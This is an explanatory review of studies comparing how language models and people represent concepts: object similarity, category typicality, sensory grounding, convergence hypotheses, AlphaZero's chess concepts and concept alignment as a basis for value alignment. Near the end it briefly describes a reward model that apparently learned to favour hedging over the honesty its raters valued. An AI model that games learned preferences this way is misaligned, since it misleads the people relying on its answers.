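A chatbot learns from more text about cows than anyone could read, and it can define "cow" when asked. Researchers can therefore give it much the same tests that psychologists give people. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the numbers it uses to represent each word. The results conflict, partly because the studies measure different parts of what people know when they have a concept.

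### Choosing among named objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported some of the strongest evidence of similarity in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They gave the odd-one-out task to several models, chiefly GPT-3.5, which worked from text, and an early version of Google's Gemini that could also process pictures. They collected 4.7 million choices about the 1,854 objects in THINGS, about as many as people had supplied, and fitted 66 dimensions to them. The dimensions were interpretable, grouped objects into kinds much as people do, and corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces. According to Xinhua (2025), the models that accept pictures matched people's choices better than the others.

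The human choices had also produced 66 dimensions, but that match means little because the number depends on the amount of data and the fitting method. Interpretable dimensions can also hide differences, as VGG-16's apparent animal dimension did. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as "not identical to human ones". Both main models are now several generations old.

Agreement is weaker on some materials. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and people made the same choice on 47% of the sets of three, where guessing would give 33%. For objects, even a perfect model could match only about 67% of individual answers. If the limit for materials is similar, GPT-4o's score was less than halfway between guessing and that limit.

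Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to find out what makes some models more similar to people than others. They asked 77 open models, with between 100 million and 42 billion weights, 35,000 questions each about 128 THINGS objects. A question might ask whether a banjo or a car is more similar to a lion. From each model's answers they built a map in 30 dimensions, with similar objects close together, and then rotated, shifted and scaled it to fit a map of human choices as closely as possible. The score is

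R² = 1 − (remaining squared distance between the maps) / (squared spread of the human map),

so 1 is a perfect fit.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and suitable answers, was the best predictor of a good fit. Instruction-tuned models had an R² about 0.13 higher when the other features were equal. Larger models also fitted better, but size had no additional predictive value once the researchers accounted for instruction tuning and layer width. Where developers had released versions of a model from different stages of training, the fit improved after training on example answers and again after training on preference data, but hardly changed after training on answers that a program can check.

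That pattern suggests that people's answers and preferences bring a model closer to human concepts, which would be an important benefit of buying them. But it could also arise because models without instruction tuning often fail to answer the question properly, and stray answers make a worse map whatever the model's concepts are like. The study compared existing models and did not train any for the purpose, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

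A model's general ability did not guarantee that it fitted people's choices well. GPT-5.4, a strong model from 2026, fitted them less well than some open models with much lower scores on reasoning tests. FastText, a simple system that stores one fixed list of numbers per word, did surprisingly well. High accuracy on ImageNet had not guaranteed a good fit for vision networks either.

Training on pictures did not help in this study, and seemed to do slight harm after the researchers accounted for other features. This need not contradict the Xinhua report, because few of the models Studdiford and colleagues tested had trained on pictures. They also gave every model only the objects' names, while the people had seen photographs.

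### Category boundaries and typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined models' representations instead of their answers. The researchers collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, including the one in which students disagreed about bookends. Each of the more than 40 open models they tested represents a word as a list of numbers. They used a standard program called k-means to sort each model's lists into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the categories, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning identical.

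Scores from each model's best layer averaged about 0.55, so the models partly reproduced human category boundaries. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. One model was saved at 57 stages of training, and most of its agreement with human categories appeared early.

The models captured typicality much less well. If a model represents typicality as closeness to the category's name, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15 for most recent models and 0.38 for BERT.

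This is a narrow test, because a model could store typicality in some other form. The text-based lists that Zheng and colleagues tested predicted typicality as well as SPoSE did, so text contains information about which birds are typical. Shani and colleagues found that this information isn't easy to see in the distances between a model's words. They could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose internal numbers are not public.

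They explain the difference by a trade-off between compression and meaning. The word "bird" compresses thousands of species into one category. Having fewer categories saves more, but it also puts less similar things together. Their measure adds the two costs:

L = I + β × D, where I = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c.

Here n is the number of items and n_c the number in category c. I is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is, so broad categories have a low I. D is the average squared distance between an item and the average of its category. β is the weight given to D, which Shani and colleagues set to 1. A lower L means a more efficient set of categories.

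Suppose a model represents each of eight animals by a single number. Robin, sparrow and eagle are at 0, penguin is at 4, and trout, cod, salmon and herring are at 6. Sorting them into four birds and four fish gives I = 1 and D = 1.5, so L is 2.5. Grouping the penguin with the fish instead lowers I to 0.95 and D to 0.4, so L is 1.35. By this measure, the second grouping is more efficient, even though it puts a bird with the fish.

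The models' clusters always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning. But the comparison favours the models, because k-means chooses clusters to make D small using the model's own numbers, and people don't categorise things by those numbers. Human categories would therefore tend to have a higher L even if a model's representations were rather human-like. The result is good evidence that people do not group things by distances in the model's representations alone, which fits the finding that they classify animals partly by hidden causes. It is weaker evidence that models sacrifice meaning, especially since L did not predict how well the models did on a test of general knowledge.

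### What text leaves out about the senses

People know what a rose smells like, but most language models have only descriptions of it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. "Grounding" is the connection between a word and experience of the thing it stands for.

The team used ratings of about 4,442 words, given by about 4,300 people in two earlier projects. Seven of the rated qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, were not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movement, such as how much one experiences it by moving the torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the same words. The table counts the cases in which the researchers did not find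 that a model agreed with people less than people agree with one another.

| Kind of quality | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The decline from the top row to the bottom supports the team's conclusion that language alone gives a poor account of sensation and movement. But all the matches in the lower two rows were GPT-4's, so the weakness was already shrinking among models that are now obsolete. GPT-4 had also trained on pictures. It improved on GPT-3.5 most in the qualities most closely related to vision, which suggests that the pictures helped.

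Text can still convey a good deal about the senses. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of sensations are. The answers correlated with people's in all six datasets, and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, on which notes an octave apart lie close together. Plenty of writing implies that orange lies between red and yellow, but very little covers what Xu and colleagues asked about, such as how people move their torso near a flower. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movement in words.

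A fairer test of grounding would compare two models that differ only in whether they have trained on pictures. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, tried to do this by testing Meta's Llama models on text-only questions. In the smaller pair, the version with vision answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the version without it. In the larger pair, the scores were 85.5% and 78.8%. The gap was widest on questions about concrete things, which people can see or touch.

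It is doubtful that vision caused these gains. When Meta released the vision models in 2024, it said it had added image processing without changing the language model's weights, so that performance on text would stay the same. A gain of almost ten points on text alone may therefore come from some other difference between the versions, such as how they handled the prompts. The pattern for concrete questions is interesting but needs to be repeated with models trained for the comparison.

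### Answers on request and answers volunteered

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) helps explain why studies of language models disagree, because it gave the same models two kinds of test. It examined 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its results are much more recent than those of Xu and colleagues.

In the first test, models listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and word associations. For each type, they then measured whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from models. The correlation was at most 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about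 0.97. For a second set of 236 abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

The human figures are averages over many people, and one person's list would match a group's less closely. But individual variation doesn't explain why models gave far more word associations and far fewer emotions than people did. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The researchers used another language model to sort the answers, but re-sorting some by hand changed the correlations by only about 0.01.

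In the second test, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 named qualities, including colour, movement, emotion and morality. The best correlation with people's ratings was now 0.76, compared with an estimated human limit of 0.89, and larger models did better. The models could provide this information when asked about a specific quality, but it otherwise had little influence on what they said about a word.

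An odd-one-out question is also narrow, since it names three objects and allows three answers. A model's answers to such questions can closely match people's even if its free descriptions match poorly and its distances between words don't reflect typicality. Which result matters depends on how the model will be used. The second test is reassuring for a researcher who wants a model to predict people's ratings, but not for one who wants it to stand in for people describing justice in their own words.

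A model can also fail to use knowledge it has just stated. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. One was the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that broke it, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

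The seven models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also often failed to write or edit examples to fit the concept. People who can define an ABAB rhyme scheme seldom make such mistakes, which is why a teacher can learn a lot from a few exam questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a machine only if the machine misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

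The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the error rates are probably out of date. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates. It also applies to the studies that found similarity, because a model that agrees with people on one kind of question may not agree with them on another.

### Whether good learners converge

Some researchers expect these differences to shrink as models improve, because anything that learns well is learning about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different networks are converging on the same representation of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Fewer representations will work for a network that must do many tasks, and a larger network is more likely to find one that does.

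Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They consider an idealised learner that gives things similar representations if they tend to occur together. For two things a and b, the similarity it learns is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. If cows appear in 10% of scenes, grass in 20% and both together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5 and its logarithm is 0.92. A learner would get the same result from photographs or from captions, provided the captions mentioned cows and grass as often as they appeared.

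The evidence so far shows partial convergence. Huh and colleagues took about a thousand pictures with their captions and checked whether each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model were also its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the best score was about 0.16, or between one and two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The researchers left open whether 0.16 is a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

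Even if models converged completely, they would not necessarily converge on human concepts. Models that learn from which things occur together treat a cow and grass as similar, although people consider a cow more like a goat. Captions also omit what their writers take for granted, so things appear in different proportions in text and in pictures.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more directly about concepts. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it. The path of each molecule in a balloon is irrelevant to someone across the room, who needs at most the gas's temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth expects a wide range of learners to discover summaries like these, and thinks most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind.

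In later work with David Lorell, he gave conditions under which two learners must agree. One example is a thousand flips of a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The 60% is a summary of the flips that meets two conditions. First, someone who knows it can't predict one flip any better by seeing another, so it accounts for everything the flips have in common. Second, one can estimate it almost as well after leaving out any single flip. If two learners make the same predictions about the flips and each has a summary that meets both conditions, the summaries contain nearly the same information. One learner might store "60%" and the other "three to two", but each can convert the other's summary into its own.

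"Bird" comes close to meeting these conditions, since feathers, beaks and wings occur together and any few of them are enough to identify a bird. Rosch and colleagues found no attribute that all furniture shares, so "furniture" does not come close. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to expect agreement about birds and chairs than about furniture or games. It also assumes that both learners divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions, which is much of what needs to be shown.

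In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether a single network represents number the same way across different kinds of picture. For pictures of dots, spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits, they measured how the network's representation changes between two and three. If the network had one general concept of adding one to two, the change would point in the same direction for fingers as for dots.

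Across 46 networks, the direction was consistent within each kind of picture but carried over from one kind to another in only 47% of cases. It carried over in 52% of cases for the change from clean to dirty, as in kitchens and carpets, and in 18% for dry to wet. Networks with the most consistent directions within one kind of picture also tended to carry them over to others, as one would expect if general concepts form gradually. Models trained on captions did especially well, plausibly because the word "three" can appear under both a picture of fingers and a picture of dots, while nothing in the pictures themselves links the two.

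Other findings fit with convergence. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that language models organise concepts much like WikiData, a database of facts that people maintain. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites evidence that a language model's representation of a scene's caption corresponds to brain activity in people looking at that scene. But language models learn from what people write, so their agreement with people might come from copying. A machine that arrived at human concepts without learning anything from people would be much stronger evidence of convergence.

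### What AlphaZero knew about chess

AlphaZero is close to such a machine. Google DeepMind's program learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) found that its network represented many concepts that chess players use, such as which side has more valuable pieces. It learned these from the game alone, as the convergence hypotheses predict.

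In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's representation. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so they could compare its representations z⁺ of positions on the line it preferred with its representations z⁻ of positions on a line it rejected. They looked for a direction v, with as many zero entries as possible, such that v·z⁺ is at least as large as v·z⁻. Such a direction describes something that the preferred positions have more of.

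Most of these directions would be useless to a person, so the team filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version choose the right moves in other positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with those of strong human players, and kept concepts that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's play.

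Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves for those positions, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time, although nobody had named or defined the concepts for them. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since no control group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Four players is also a very small sample.

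The experiment gives some support to both sides. A machine that learned alone shared many of people's concepts and also had some that the best players seem to have lacked. Those players could learn at least some of them from examples. However, the first filter had removed anything that a weaker network could not learn, so the study provides little evidence about concepts that people cannot learn at all. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear aim, while nothing similar determines which objects count as furniture.

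### Whether a machine must share concepts to learn values

Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a machine has to get people's concepts right before it can learn what they want. Their first premise is that what people value, and can value, depends on the concepts they use to understand their situation. Their second is that a machine that learns from behaviour observes only what people do, which several combinations of concepts and values could explain. If the machine assumes the wrong concepts, it will therefore infer the wrong values.

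Rane and colleagues analyse this with simulated agents that find their way around obstacles. For a simple example of the same kind, suppose a tea stall is eight steps away, and a coffee stall behind a hedge is four steps away through a gap or twelve steps away around the hedge. The person buys tea. If each step reduces a drink's value by one unit and the person knew about the gap, tea must be worth at least four units more to them than coffee, because they walked four extra steps for it. If they didn't know that one could go through the hedge, they saved four steps by choosing tea, so coffee could be worth up to four units more. A machine that assumes the person knows about the gap may keep bringing tea to someone who prefers coffee, and observing them buy tea every morning would only make it more certain.

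The remedy they propose is to infer concepts and values together. The probability of a combination is proportional to

P(behaviour | values, concepts) × P(values) × P(concepts).

The machine then allows that the person may prefer coffee until it has evidence about the hedge, such as seeing them go the long way round on another errand. In an experiment, people interpreting someone else's actions also took into account how that person might understand the situation.

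The case for getting people's concepts right is strong, but a machine can represent those concepts without sharing them. The machine in the example knows about the gap and can still consider that the person may not. A parent whose child calls every animal a dog can work out what the child wants without adopting the child's category. A machine with concepts as foreign as AlphaZero's could in principle do the same, although it would need a good model of people as well as of the world. One could also object that someone who fails to notice a gap is missing a fact, not a concept. The reasoning has the same form in both cases, but it is much easier to list the gaps someone may have missed than the ways they may be dividing up the world.

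Another reply is that developers can get useful behaviour from an imperfect match between human and machine concepts. InstructGPT learned from contractors' comparisons without any separate step to match their concepts, and people still preferred it to GPT-3. But its reward model probably learned to favour hedging instead of the honesty that the contractors valued, since both fitted the same comparisons. Rane and colleagues predict this kind of failure. A machine with roughly the right concepts may do well on familiar requests and go wrong where the honest answer and the hedged answer differ.

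Models also can't always learn concepts first and values second. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared how two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT, represent sentences of different kinds. They divided the distance between sentences of different kinds by the distance between sentences of the same kind, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. For computer science and Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT. For hateful and other tweets about the 2020 American election, it was 1.01 in both.

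Part of that difference comes from the texts. The tweets were all about one subject, while computer science and Shakespeare share hardly any vocabulary. There were also only 100 sentences of each kind, and a trained classifier might find a boundary that comparing average distances would not reveal. But people disagree about hate speech too, often because they disagree about which remarks are wrong and how much harm they do. A machine could not fully learn this concept before it started learning people's values, because deciding what counts as hate speech involves a judgement about values.
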